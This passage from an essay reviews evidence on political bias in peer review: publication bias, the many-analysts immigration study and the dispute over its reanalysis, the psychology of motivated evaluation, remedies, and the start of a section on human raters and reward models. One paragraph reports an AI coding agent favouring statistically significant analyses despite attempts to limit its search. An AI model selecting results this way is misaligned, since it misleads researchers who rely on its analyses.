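Another approach is to look for studies missing from the published literature. *Black and White discrimination in the United States* (Zigerell, 2018) pooled 17 survey experiments on racial bias, some of which had never been fully reported in a journal or academic book. All 17 came from the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American programme that runs experiments on national samples for researchers whose proposals it accepts. White participants showed no net discrimination for or against white people, while black participants showed a small to moderate preference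 for black people.

Neither result fits the view, common on the left, that discrimination by white Americans is widespread. Political bias among referees could therefore explain why the unreported experiments were never published, but so could a lack of findings, because null results on any subject are hard to publish. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 studies from the same programme. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the unpublished null results were never written up, so referees never saw them.

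Authors might have left such experiments unpublished because they found null results dull, expected hostile referees, or disliked the findings themselves. The self-censorship that academics report in surveys would keep studies out of journals just as rejection would.

The invented example in the table shows how little we can learn about referee bias from published papers. Researchers complete 100 studies with left-congenial findings and 100 with right-congenial ones. They submit 80 of the left-congenial papers, editors send all 80 to referees, and journals publish 32.

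| Where right-congenial studies are lost | Submitted | Sent to referees | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors hold more of them back | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Editors reject more of them without review | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| Referees reject more of them | 80 | 80 | 16 |

Journal readers would see 32 left-congenial papers and 16 right-congenial ones in every case. Finding the other 84 right-congenial studies in an archive would not help, because the archive doesn't record who stopped each one from being published. Researchers would have to ask the authors whether they had submitted the work and, if they had, see the referees' reports.

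The archive could at least help to separate the effect of politics from the general dislike of null results. Someone could compare null results unwelcome to the left with null results unwelcome to the right, such as an experiment in which a supposed harm of welfare benefits did not appear. If researchers wrote up the second kind more often, a general dislike of null results would not alone explain the difference.

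### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The most discussed recent evidence concerns the stage before refereeing. In a many-analysts study, many teams answer the same question with the same data, so differences between their answers must come from the teams' choices. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports one such study, on whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes.

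The organisers recruited researchers in 2018 with a promise of co-authorship. Before any analysis, they asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be relaxed or made tougher, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Each team then reproduced a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had found that immigration did not affect support for social programmes in 17 European countries. The teams then extended that study in whatever way they thought best. They had five waves of an international survey on whether the government should be responsible for such things as jobs, health care and housing.

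The results differed widely. The organisers coded every decision they could identify, but more than 95 per cent of the variance remained unexplained. They concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation.

Borjas and Breznau reached a different conclusion from the same data, which cover 158 researchers in 71 teams and 1,253 statistical models. They argue that the original analysis missed the influence of politics because it compared teams that used similar models. If politics affects which model a team chooses, holding the model constant removes that effect. Similarly, comparing pay only among people with the same job title would miss discrimination in promotions.

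A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2. Each estimate in the table is the change in the probability of supporting social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The adjusted figures account for each team's size, skills, experience and academic disciplines.

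| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Adjusted difference from moderate teams | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Average referee score | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

Pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration increases support for social programmes, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it reduces support. After adjustment, the gap between their estimates was 0.085 (95 per cent interval about 0.02 to 0.15), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. The practical size of this gap is less clear because two versions of the paper differ on the units. The published article describes estimates of −0.071 and 0.052 as the effects of a one-point rise in the immigrant share, but an earlier working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the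 Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024), describes them as the effects of a ten-point rise.

Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine attitudes to several programmes into one score
- whether to measure the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
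- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these decisions. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from each combination and found that these averages accounted for 68 per cent of the gap between the two sides, or 54 per cent when they measured a team's politics another way.

That calculation is partly circular. When only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's own average, so it will seem to explain the team's result whatever the real cause was. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this must have happened often, although many teams used more than one combination. Borjas and Breznau report that only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest, which is where the problem would be worst.

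The teams may also have been answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the organisers supplied six measures of support for social policy and at least two of immigration, so the study tested several hypotheses. For example, a rise in arrivals might reduce support for public housing while a large settled immigrant population has no effect on support for pensions. Two teams could then report conflicting results and both be right. Politics might still have influenced which question each team chose, but that is a different problem from politics distorting a team's results on a given question.

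It is also not obvious which finding a supporter of immigration would want. A reader commenting on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes. They would welcome a finding that it does, which Borjas and Breznau associate with opponents of immigration.

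Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the experiment was not designed to test their hypothesis, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. Only 7.7 per cent of the researchers answered 1 or 2, so there were only nine anti-immigration teams, and a team with one restrictionist and two moderates could count as one. Some researchers may have concealed restrictionist views because they knew the organisers would see their answers. Because the researchers' politics were not randomly assigned, the teams may also have differed in other ways that affected their results.

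The data also contain no record of the models that teams tried and discarded. A researcher might have run twenty and kept the one she liked, or run one and stopped. Borjas and Breznau suggest a fairly innocent version of this, in which researchers stop searching once they find a result that fits a story they like. Software, unlike a human researcher, can be rerun to check for this kind of selection. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave data from this line of research to GPT-6-Luna, an AI system that writes and runs its own analyses, and repeated the task on different subsamples. It chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was statistically significant, despite explicit attempts to limit its search. This was a preference for significant results, not political ones, but the same method could test for a political preference.

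### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's figures but argue that the result depends on a coding error. They say the error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect of politics was no longer statistically significant. The effect was also indistinguishable from zero when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 study, which Breznau co-authored.

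The problem is that the model adjusts for academic discipline by giving each mix of disciplines its own baseline, so it compares teams only with others of the same mix. If a team is the only one with its mix, the baseline absorbs that team's average estimate, and the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of politics. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the four teams were in this position. They made up about 6 per cent of the teams and supplied about 6 per cent of the estimates.

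The adjustment matters because the gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033 without it. Adjusting for discipline produced most of the increase to 0.085. An adjustment can legitimately reveal a hidden relationship. Suppose sociologists used methods that gave lower estimates whatever their politics, and most pro-immigration teams consisted of sociologists. The effects of discipline and politics would cancel out in the raw averages, and comparing sociologists only with each other would reveal the effect of politics.

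Auspurg and Brüderl reply, in a passage the blog post quotes, that such patterns are rare and often mean the model is wrong, unless there is a good theoretical reason to expect them. Borjas and Breznau did offer a reason, that disciplines differ in both methods and politics. But they did not show that these differences run in the directions needed to hide an effect.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) respond in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that the critique gives them no reason to change their conclusions. Whether the result holds when the four teams are included matters more than whether "error" is the right word. As some evidence against the critique, their original article had reported similar results with two other adjustments for discipline, one of which used only the corresponding author's field.

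Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and found an effect with a p-value below 0.10 in 88 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 and found a significant positive effect in three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. The two results are compatible because each side chose which models to include. Most of the 883 models were different combinations of a few choices, so one unsuitable choice could affect hundreds of them.

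The threshold of 0.10 has drawn criticism too. In *The new rule in economics*, a post on his statistics blog, Gelman (2026) objects that the article starred estimates with p-values below 0.10, when 0.05 is the usual limit, and that a table in the reply starred p-values below 0.20. Economists answered in the comments that a star at 0.10 is normal in their field, though none defended 0.20. The criticism applies to the simplest measure, each team's average answer about immigration law, whose effect narrowly missed the 0.05 limit, but not to the adjusted gap between the two extreme groups, which had a p-value of 0.008.

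In a preprint of their reply, posted under the same title, Breznau and Borjas (2026) accuse Auspurg and Brüderl of bias in return, because the two have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with all of them. If half of all studies were robust and the two critics had picked ten at random, the chance of all ten failing would have been about one in a thousand. But critics rarely pick at random, and anyone who checks only suspicious results will find many bad ones. The critics' record has no bearing on how the model should treat four teams.

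A result that can disappear when four teams are included is weak evidence that politics affected the findings, but the sample is also too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### What the referee scores measure

Participants in the experiment also reviewed one another's research designs. On average, moderate teams scored 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, anti-immigration teams 0.03 above and pro-immigration teams 0.33 below. These differences alone don't establish that referees marked teams down for having strong opinions.

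The referees could not have done that deliberately. The organisers randomly assigned four or five referees to each design, and the referees and teams did not know each other's identities. The referees read a description of the statistical model and its variables but saw no results, so they would have had to guess a team's politics from choices such as whether to include the 2016 survey. The order of the scores also doesn't fit simple partisanship, because nearly half the participants strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws, yet the pro-immigration teams scored lowest.

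Borjas and Breznau go further and argue that political bias among referees could not have affected the scores, because assignment was random and double-blind. Random assignment alone doesn't guarantee this. It gives every team a similar mix of referees, but if the whole pool leans one way, so will each team's mix. Suppose half the referees took 0.4 points off designs that tended to produce anti-immigration results, and 8 per cent took 0.4 off designs with the opposite tendency. Anti-immigration teams would lose 0.2 points on average and pro-immigration teams only 0.03. The better protection was that referees did not see the results and so had little idea which results a design would tend to produce.

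A more likely explanation is that referees preferred familiar designs. All the teams had begun by reproducing the same null result, and moderate teams tended to stay closer to it. Borjas and Breznau accept this possibility and add that an unconventional design may be closer to the truth than a conventional one. A conference abstract on the same data, *Bias Induced By a Researcher's Political Ideology in the Production of Research Findings* (2025), made the stronger claim that the lower-rated models were the mechanism behind the biased results. But in the published article, giving more weight to higher-scoring models did not change the main result. Referees who judged only the design would apparently have done little to remove the difference between the two sides.

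A more direct test would compare the scores that referees with different views of immigration gave to the same team. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, either in the original study or in the dispute that followed. It would be difficult because restrictionists probably wrote few of the reviews. Seventy-one teams with four or five reviews each makes about 320 reviews. If all participants reviewed equally often, restrictionists would have written about 25 of them, and only about three of those would concern anti-immigration teams. Comparing strongly pro-immigration referees with moderate ones would be more practical, but it would show only whether they preferred different designs, because none of them saw any findings.

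### Separating referees from authors

The many-analysts study shows what authors do when no referee can stop them, because the organisers collected every team's results regardless of its scores, whereas published work is what remains after authors, editors and referees have all made their choices. Neither shows a referee judging a paper whose conclusion he can see.

Combining published work with shared data would not separate the influence of referees from that of authors. Authors who expect hostile referees may choose a safer question or drop the project, so referees can influence the literature without rejecting anything. Conversely, if authors analyse data to suit their politics, the papers they submit will be one-sided, and even fair referees would accept a one-sided selection.

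A journal's own archive could provide better evidence of referee bias. When a liberal and a conservative referee have reviewed the same manuscript, the author's choices and the quality of the work are the same for both. If each group gave higher marks than the other to papers congenial to its own side, differences between the papers could not explain it. The journal would need to know its referees' politics and have enough conservatives among them. Editors would also have to assign referees at random, because an editor who reserves conservative referees for papers she already doubts would create a pattern that referee bias did not cause. In matched-manuscript experiments, researchers avoid these difficulties by writing the paper themselves, so these experiments remain the better evidence about referees, even though there are few of them.

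## Why evaluators mark down findings they dislike

Matched manuscripts can show that a finding lowered a referee's marks, but not why. The referee may have searched harder for flaws than she would in a paper she liked, or simply thought the result unlikely. She may have felt that accepting it would mean siding against her own group, or worried about what readers would do with it. The remedy depends on the reason, and a referee who only finds a result hard to believe may have done nothing wrong. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations, mostly in experiments on students and members of the public.

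### Uneven scrutiny

A referee who examines unwelcome papers more closely than welcome ones will find more wrong with them, even if every flaw she reports is real. Lord, Ross and Lepper argued in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979) that people with strong opinions accept agreeable evidence at face value but criticise disagreeable evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one reporting that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

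The students saw the result of each study, then its details, criticisms of it and a reply to them. They rated how well the researchers had conducted each study on a scale from −8 to 8. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) includes an exact replication, run online in 2014 with 118 people. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
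|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

Readers on each side gave a higher rating to the study they agreed with. The interaction between the reader's view and the finding was 4.9 points in 1979 and about 6 in 2014. But Lord and colleagues chose the students in the 1979 study for their firm views, so referees with milder opinions would probably show a smaller gap.

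In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published a health experiment that came closer to measuring scrutiny than these ratings, which don't show how closely anyone read. Students tested their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency, using a paper strip that gave everyone the same result. Those who thought the result was bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test.

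Lord and colleagues' claim that reading mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart has held up less well than their finding of uneven ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and some polarization when they asked people how much their own attitudes had changed. But according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization does occur, but infrequently, and that some apparent cases were people with no initial opinion forming one.

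The original experiment also lacked a control group, because every student read one study on each side. In the larger experiment that contained the 2014 replication, the researchers randomly varied how many studies for and against deterrence each person read. Among people whose initial attitudes were not extreme, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence.

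People can therefore call a study poor and still learn from it. That is reassuring about public debate but less so about refereeing, because an editor receives the referee's rating and doesn't see whether the study shifted the referee's opinion.

### When disbelief is reasonable

A referee can rate identical methods differently depending on the result, even if she doesn't want either result to be true. Suppose she thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true. After reading only the method section of a study that tests it, she thinks the study is 70 per cent likely to be sound. Sound studies report the truth 90 per cent of the time, while unsound ones report each result half the time.

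If the study is sound, it will favour the claim with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and go against it with probability 0.26. If it is unsound, both probabilities are 0.5. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that the study is sound once she sees the result:

- after a result for the claim, 0.7 × 0.74 / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.78
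- after a result against it, 0.7 × 0.26 / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.55

Both studies had the same method section, yet she now has good reason to trust one much more than the other. If she had started with no opinion, giving the claim a probability of 0.5, neither result would have changed her view of the study. Ordinary disbelief should therefore produce a larger gap among people who are surer of their beliefs, which is the pattern Koehler found among graduate students. But loyalty would produce the same pattern, since people tend to be surest about the beliefs they care most about.

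The lower rating is reasonable only if the result is evidence about the study's quality that the rest of the paper doesn't provide. Readers can't see how carefully assistants collected the data or how many analyses the authors discarded, and a very surprising result is some evidence of careless collection or selective reporting. The more a referee can learn about the study's quality from the method section, the less she can infer from the result. If the method section had made her 95 per cent sure that the study was sound, a contrary result would have lowered that only to 91 per cent. If a form asks whether the sample was large enough to test the claim, she can answer from the sample size and the design, so her answer should not depend on the result.

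The reviewer makes a mistake if she then uses the lowered rating to protect the belief that produced it, because she counts her prior belief twice. After a result against the claim, her belief in it should fall from 0.80 to 0.53, which already allows for a 30 per cent chance that the study is unsound. If she first lowers her rating of the study from 0.70 to 0.55 because she doubts the result, then updates her belief as if 0.55 were a separate judgement of the method, her belief falls only to 0.61.

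| | Belief in the claim, updated correctly | Belief in the claim, counting the prior twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before any study | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one result for it | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| After one result against it | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| After one of each | 0.80 | 0.86 or 0.90, depending on the order |

Two equally good studies with opposite results should leave a referee's belief unchanged. A referee who counts her prior twice becomes more convinced of her original view, and a sceptic who began by giving the hypothesis a probability of 0.20 would end at 0.10 or 0.14. This error in reasoning produces the polarization that Lord and colleagues described, without any political motive.

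A journal can count the same surprise against a paper twice, even if everyone involved reasons correctly. The referee reports a weak method, partly because the result surprised her. The editor, who is from the same field and equally surprised, reads her report as independent confirmation of his doubts and rejects the paper. To avoid this, a referee could describe the flaws she would have noticed whatever the result, and state separately how surprising she finds it.

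### Partisan bias in 51 experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is the largest summary of experiments on political evaluation, a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In every experiment, liberals and conservatives evaluated closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. In some, the experimenters varied the content, such as a study's result, and in others the source, such as the party behind a welfare policy.

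The correlation between how congenial information was to participants and how favourably they evaluated it averaged 0.245 (95 per cent interval 0.208 to 0.280), which corresponds to a bias of roughly half a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference well within sampling error. It averaged 0.268 in the 16 experiments that used scientific information, so participants were no more even-handed about science.

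In the earlier example of a journal that accepts the top 10 per cent of papers, a penalty of half a standard deviation would cut acceptances to under 4 per cent. Referees may well be less biased than these participants, who did not have to give reasons to an editor and did not expect to meet the researcher at a conference. The average is also probably too high, because the nine unpublished experiments averaged 0.139, about half the 0.266 for published ones. Bias varied so much between experiments that Ditto and colleagues expect the true effect in a new one to fall anywhere between zero and 0.49.

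Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that the experimenters had chosen issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between liberals and conservatives. They also cited other research suggesting that liberals more often have the habits of mind that lead to sound beliefs. Ditto (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the topics included abortion, gun control, immigration and affirmative action, which divide liberals and conservatives. He also saw an advantage in the fact that most of the experimenters were not comparing the two sides, because they had little reason to favour either answer.

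Both positions could be right, because the experiments measured only how people evaluate information they are given. Conservatives might, for example, avoid unwelcome information more often than liberals but judge it no more harshly when they have to read it. Refereeing is closer to the experiments, since an editor chooses what the referee reads. The two sides could also differ on particular topics even though their average bias is equal. Ditto and colleagues estimate that liberals could be slightly more biased in one experiment and conservatives slightly more biased in another.

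Baron and Jost made a more basic objection, that the behaviour in these experiments is not irrational. They consider it incoherent to speak of bias without a standard of accuracy, and think people may reasonably judge new information by what they already believe. Ditto replied that a prior belief should influence what a person concludes about the death penalty after reading a study, but not how well she thinks the researchers carried it out, so his team had left out experiments that measured only people's final opinions. He added that someone who judged studies purely by their fit with her beliefs could never discover that she was wrong.

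The worked example supports part of each argument. A fair reader can judge a study less sound because its result is unexpected, so, contrary to Ditto's reply, uneven ratings alone don't prove bias. But Baron and Jost's defence applies only to flaws the reader has to guess at, and it doesn't justify counting her prior belief twice.

Ditto and colleagues admit that no experiment of this kind can fully separate wishes from expectations, because information that changes what people want to believe may also change what they have reason to expect. The best attempts have kept expectations equal. The saliva experiment, for example, gave students the same evidence about their health and varied only what the test strip's reaction meant. Ditto also cites experiments in which people's emotional reactions accounted for their harsher judgements of unwelcome evidence, which we would not expect if people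 judged evidence only against their expectations.

### Loyalty to a group

An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can make her lose the trust of friends who disagree. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people therefore credit or dismiss evidence in ways that fit the values of their groups, a habit he calls identity-protective cognition. On this account, a biased reader isn't necessarily being foolish, because keeping that trust may matter more to her than having an accurate view of the climate.

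In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan, participants took a short test of reflective thinking. Some were then told that people who accept climate change do better on the test and are more open-minded, while others were told that sceptics do better and are more open-minded. Participants thought the test more valid when they were told that their own side did better. Ditto and colleagues calculate a bias of 0.25 for liberals and 0.23 for conservatives. The experiment used no evidence about the climate, so loyalty to one's own side is a natural explanation. Still, people who already believed that their side was more thoughtful had some reason to doubt a test that ranked it lower.

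Kahan (2015) later asked whether scientists are any different. Sociologists have long documented how theoretical commitments and social identities affect what scientists observe and how they explain anomalies. But a referee has different incentives from an ordinary voter. Her report can affect whether a paper is published, and usually only the editor knows she wrote it, so she can recommend publishing an unwelcome finding without her friends knowing. If people show political loyalty mainly to protect their reputations, anonymous referees should be less biased than referees who sign their reports. An editor could test this by randomly deciding which referees must sign.

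Loyalty could also affect evaluations through a person's self-image, which anonymity would not change. *Evaluations of science are robustly biased by identity concerns* reports three preregistered experiments in which 644 people on two continents read summaries of invented research on an unfamiliar topic. They were more likely to believe the research when its conclusions matched how they saw themselves, and positive feelings accounted for the difference. Because the topic was unfamiliar, participants were less likely to have settled opinions about the evidence. But they could still have used themselves as evidence, doubting a general conclusion because it didn't fit their own case.

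Edge's *Coalitional Instincts*, an essay on group loyalty, argues that scientists find it especially hard to revise a factual claim that unites their group, because new evidence against the claim threatens the group itself. A party united by religious doctrine, by contrast, can change its mind about economics without calling anyone's membership into question. The essay offers no data, but its argument suggests that bias should be worst where agreeing with a finding has become a sign of belonging. Among social scientists, one example might be the idea that contact between ethnic groups reduces prejudice.

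Other psychologists attribute the bias to moral commitment rather than loyalty. In *Equalitarianism*, Winegard, Clark and colleagues (2018) proposed that many liberals are averse to inequality and want to protect groups they regard as victims. According to this theory, such people tend to believe that demographic groups don't differ biologically, that prejudice explains the gaps between them and that society should close those gaps. The theory predicts that they will resist any finding that portrays a privileged group more favorably than a disadvantaged one.

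Six of the team's eight studies tested this prediction. Liberals rated the same research as less credible when it reported that men or white people scored higher on a valued trait than when it reported that women or black people did. The effects were small to medium, and conservatives showed no consistent pattern. This fits with the equal averages in the meta-analysis, because the team chose topics that matter especially to liberals. Ditto and colleagues suggest that each side may be most biased on the issues it cares about most. Race and gender are major subjects in social science, so a bias confined to them would still affect the refereeing of many papers.

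Winegard and colleagues also tried to rule out ordinary disbelief by showing some participants both versions, one after the other. The gap between liberals' ratings of the two versions was smaller when the same people rated both than when different people's first ratings were compared. Liberals who sincerely thought one result much less plausible could have kept their ratings apart, so the smaller gap suggests they thought the two versions deserved the same mark. But people also like to appear consistent, which would narrow the gap whatever they believed. The research was a working paper in 2018, and its participants were not judging manuscripts for a journal.

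### Fear that a finding will do harm

A referee might think a study is sound and its finding true, but still not want it published. She may expect politicians to use it against immigrants, or patients to stop taking a useful drug. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 article by Cory Clark and colleagues, argues that scientists often suppress research for reasons like these. They say people who block a paper usually want to protect themselves, their colleagues or a vulnerable group, and don't think of themselves as censors.

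That article compiles surveys and cases but reports no experiment on referees. The nearest experimental evidence is the 1985 study of ethics boards, in which the boards gave the political impact of the findings as their main reason for rejecting sensitive proposals. A referee who feared harm and was honest about it would rate the method fairly and then recommend rejection. The 1975 manuscript experiment found roughly that pattern, with bias in the verdicts and little in most ratings on individual criteria, but nobody asked its referees whether they had considered harm. A less candid referee would blame the method, and an editor could not tell her report from one by a referee who disbelieved the result.

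Some journals have made harm an official consideration. In 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* published guidance that lets editors request changes to a paper, or reject it, if it could undermine the dignity or rights of a human group. Its editorial argued that possible harm to the people studied can sometimes outweigh the benefit of publication. Supporters of such rules can point out that scientists already accept limits on research to protect participants, and that a study can also harm people who didn't take part. An explicit rule also lets an author answer the objection, which she can't do if the referee hides it behind a complaint about sample size.

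The case against such rules is that referees have no particular skill at predicting what the public will do with a finding. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023), Clark and three co-authors asked American adults to read controversial findings from behavioural science and estimate how other people would react. Participants consistently overestimated harmful reactions and underestimated helpful ones, even when accurate answers earned them money. Those who overestimated harm more were also more willing to censor the research. Referees might predict reactions better than these members of the public did, though faculty misjudged even their own colleagues' views of political diversity.

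Asking referees to consider harm could also produce political bias in a field that leans one way, even if each referee applied the standard conscientiously. A paper reporting that a welfare programme discourages work might harm poor families if a government cuts the programme in response, while a paper reporting the opposite might harm them if the programme really does keep them out of work. Referees' politics will affect which of these dangers they find easier to imagine.

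### Whether scientific norms restrain referees

Van Bavel, Reinero and colleagues (2020) argue in *Breaking Groupthink* that people who worry about political bias in science overlook scientists' identification with science itself. In their view, the norms of science reward accuracy and criticism of weak evidence, and these can restrain the influence of party or ideology. Reinero's earlier study found no relationship between political slant and replication, which fits this argument but supports it only weakly because so few of the studies it examined had a slant.

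Kahan has provided some of the better evidence that professional training can limit bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), he and his colleagues gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public ambiguous legal problems and varied the politics of the people involved. Members of the public tended to interpret the law in favour of their own side. Judges and lawyers mostly didn't, although on questions outside their work, such as the risks of climate change, they divided along the same lines as everyone else. Ditto and colleagues, by contrast, cite several studies in which knowledge of a topic made political bias worse. Perhaps knowledge of a subject gives people better arguments for their side, while practice at a particular kind of judgement teaches them what to ignore. A referee has both, and these studies can't show which would affect her more.

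Research on psychologists also supports the argument about norms. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) examined how 1,096 psychologists responded when large projects repeated well-known experiments. They changed their minds substantially, though less than they should have if they trusted the results. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which comes close to directly testing working scientists for uneven scrutiny, reports no evidence that they became more critical of a replication when that would have protected an existing belief.

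Koehler's parapsychologists and sceptics did less well than the psychologists, even though both groups included scientists who presumably valued accuracy. They belonged to organisations committed to one side of a dispute, whereas few psychologists belong to a society that defends a particular laboratory effect. The replications were also large and public, and the psychologists had stated their beliefs in advance to researchers who would ask about them again. A referee working alone on a manuscript about immigration has less to hold her to her standards. The argument from norms also becomes slightly circular when applied to refereeing, since peer review is one of the main ways scientists enforce those norms on each other.

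### Remedies as tests

Carelessness would be a good explanation for this bias if people became fair when asked to be. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested this with the two death penalty studies. They told some students to be as objective as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. These students rated the studies even-handedly, and their views did not polarize.

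The contrast suggests that the students already wanted to be fair and thought they were, but didn't notice their standards shifting until they had a specific comparison to make. It also counts against the view that their ratings reflected only reasonable disbelief, because a student who thought an unlikely result was good evidence of a bad study could have answered that the opposite result would have deserved a higher mark. However, the instruction more or less told students what the researchers considered fair, and some may simply have complied. The experiment was on students, not referees, but a journal could easily test the question on referees by adding it to its review form and randomly assigning who sees it.

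People can also shift their standards by changing which qualities they count as important. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate had more formal education and the other was more streetwise. Participants gave more weight to whichever strength the man had, so they could prefer him and still feel objective. When they had to commit to criteria before learning who the candidates were, the discrimination disappeared.

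Referees are just as free to decide how much each criterion counts. One who likes a finding can praise a large sample and forgive a crude measure, and one who dislikes it can do the reverse. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent this, but a referee who has agreed that the method counts for half the mark can still give it a low score because they dislike the finding, as Mahoney's behaviourists apparently did. Uhlmann and Cohen studied gender and hiring, so their remedy still needs to be tested with political findings and real referees.

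Results-blind review, in which referees judge the question and method before they see any results, is the only one of these remedies with evidence on how referees treat manuscripts. In Mahoney's experiment, referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw favourable ones. *Comparative Political Studies* later produced an issue for which referees judged papers without results. Its guest editors, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), reported in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that referees paid more attention to theory and design but struggled with how to treat a possible null result. The editors didn't compare referees by their politics.

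Hiding the results from referees removes the occasion for uneven scrutiny, disbelief, loyalty and fear of harm all at once, so an improvement would not show which of them had caused the bias. Referees can also still dislike the question, and a proposal to study whether diversity training backfires may let them guess what the authors hope to find. Hiding the results also withholds relevant evidence. In the worked example, a contrary result was a legitimate reason to lower the estimated chance that the study was sound from 0.70 to 0.55, and a referee who never sees the result can't use that information. Journals can recover most of it by having referees check the finished paper for errors after they have accepted the plan, on the condition that an unwelcome result isn't a reason to withdraw the acceptance.

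Adversarial collaboration applies the remedy earlier, when a study is being designed. Researchers who disagree plan the study together and agree beforehand on what each theory predicts, sometimes with a neutral colleague as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is an example, about an error people make when judging probabilities. The two opponents agreed on the tests in advance but still interpreted some of the results differently. The method makes it harder for either side to complain about the design afterwards, and a referee on either side would know that someone with similar doubts had approved it. But it doesn't change how referees judge the research they receive, and this collaboration did not test how they would react. An editor could adapt the idea by asking two referees with opposing views to write a joint report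 listing the flaws they agree on.

Teaching people about a bias seems to reduce it less than changing their task does. In two of the three experiments on self-image, participants read a short tutorial on the ecological fallacy before they evaluated the research. This fallacy is drawing conclusions about an individual from facts about a group, and the researchers considered it the general form of the error. The tutorial made no difference. A brief lesson may be too weak a test of education in general, and the participants were not referees. But this result and the failure of the plain request for objectivity in 1984 give editors little reason to expect much from a paragraph about bias in their instructions to referees.

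## People who label text and rate AI answers

Companies that build AI systems rely on raters, people who label text or say which of two answers is better. Like referees, raters sometimes judge the quality of material that favours one political side. If they prefer answers that fit their own politics, a system trained on their choices may learn the same preference. Several studies connect raters' politics with their labels, but most report only correlations, and AI systems can also pick up a political slant from other sources.

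### From a rater's choice to a trained system

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The developer then has the model write two answers to the same question and asks a rater which is better. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers raters prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

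The usual formula for turning choices into scores is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability P that a rater chooses A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

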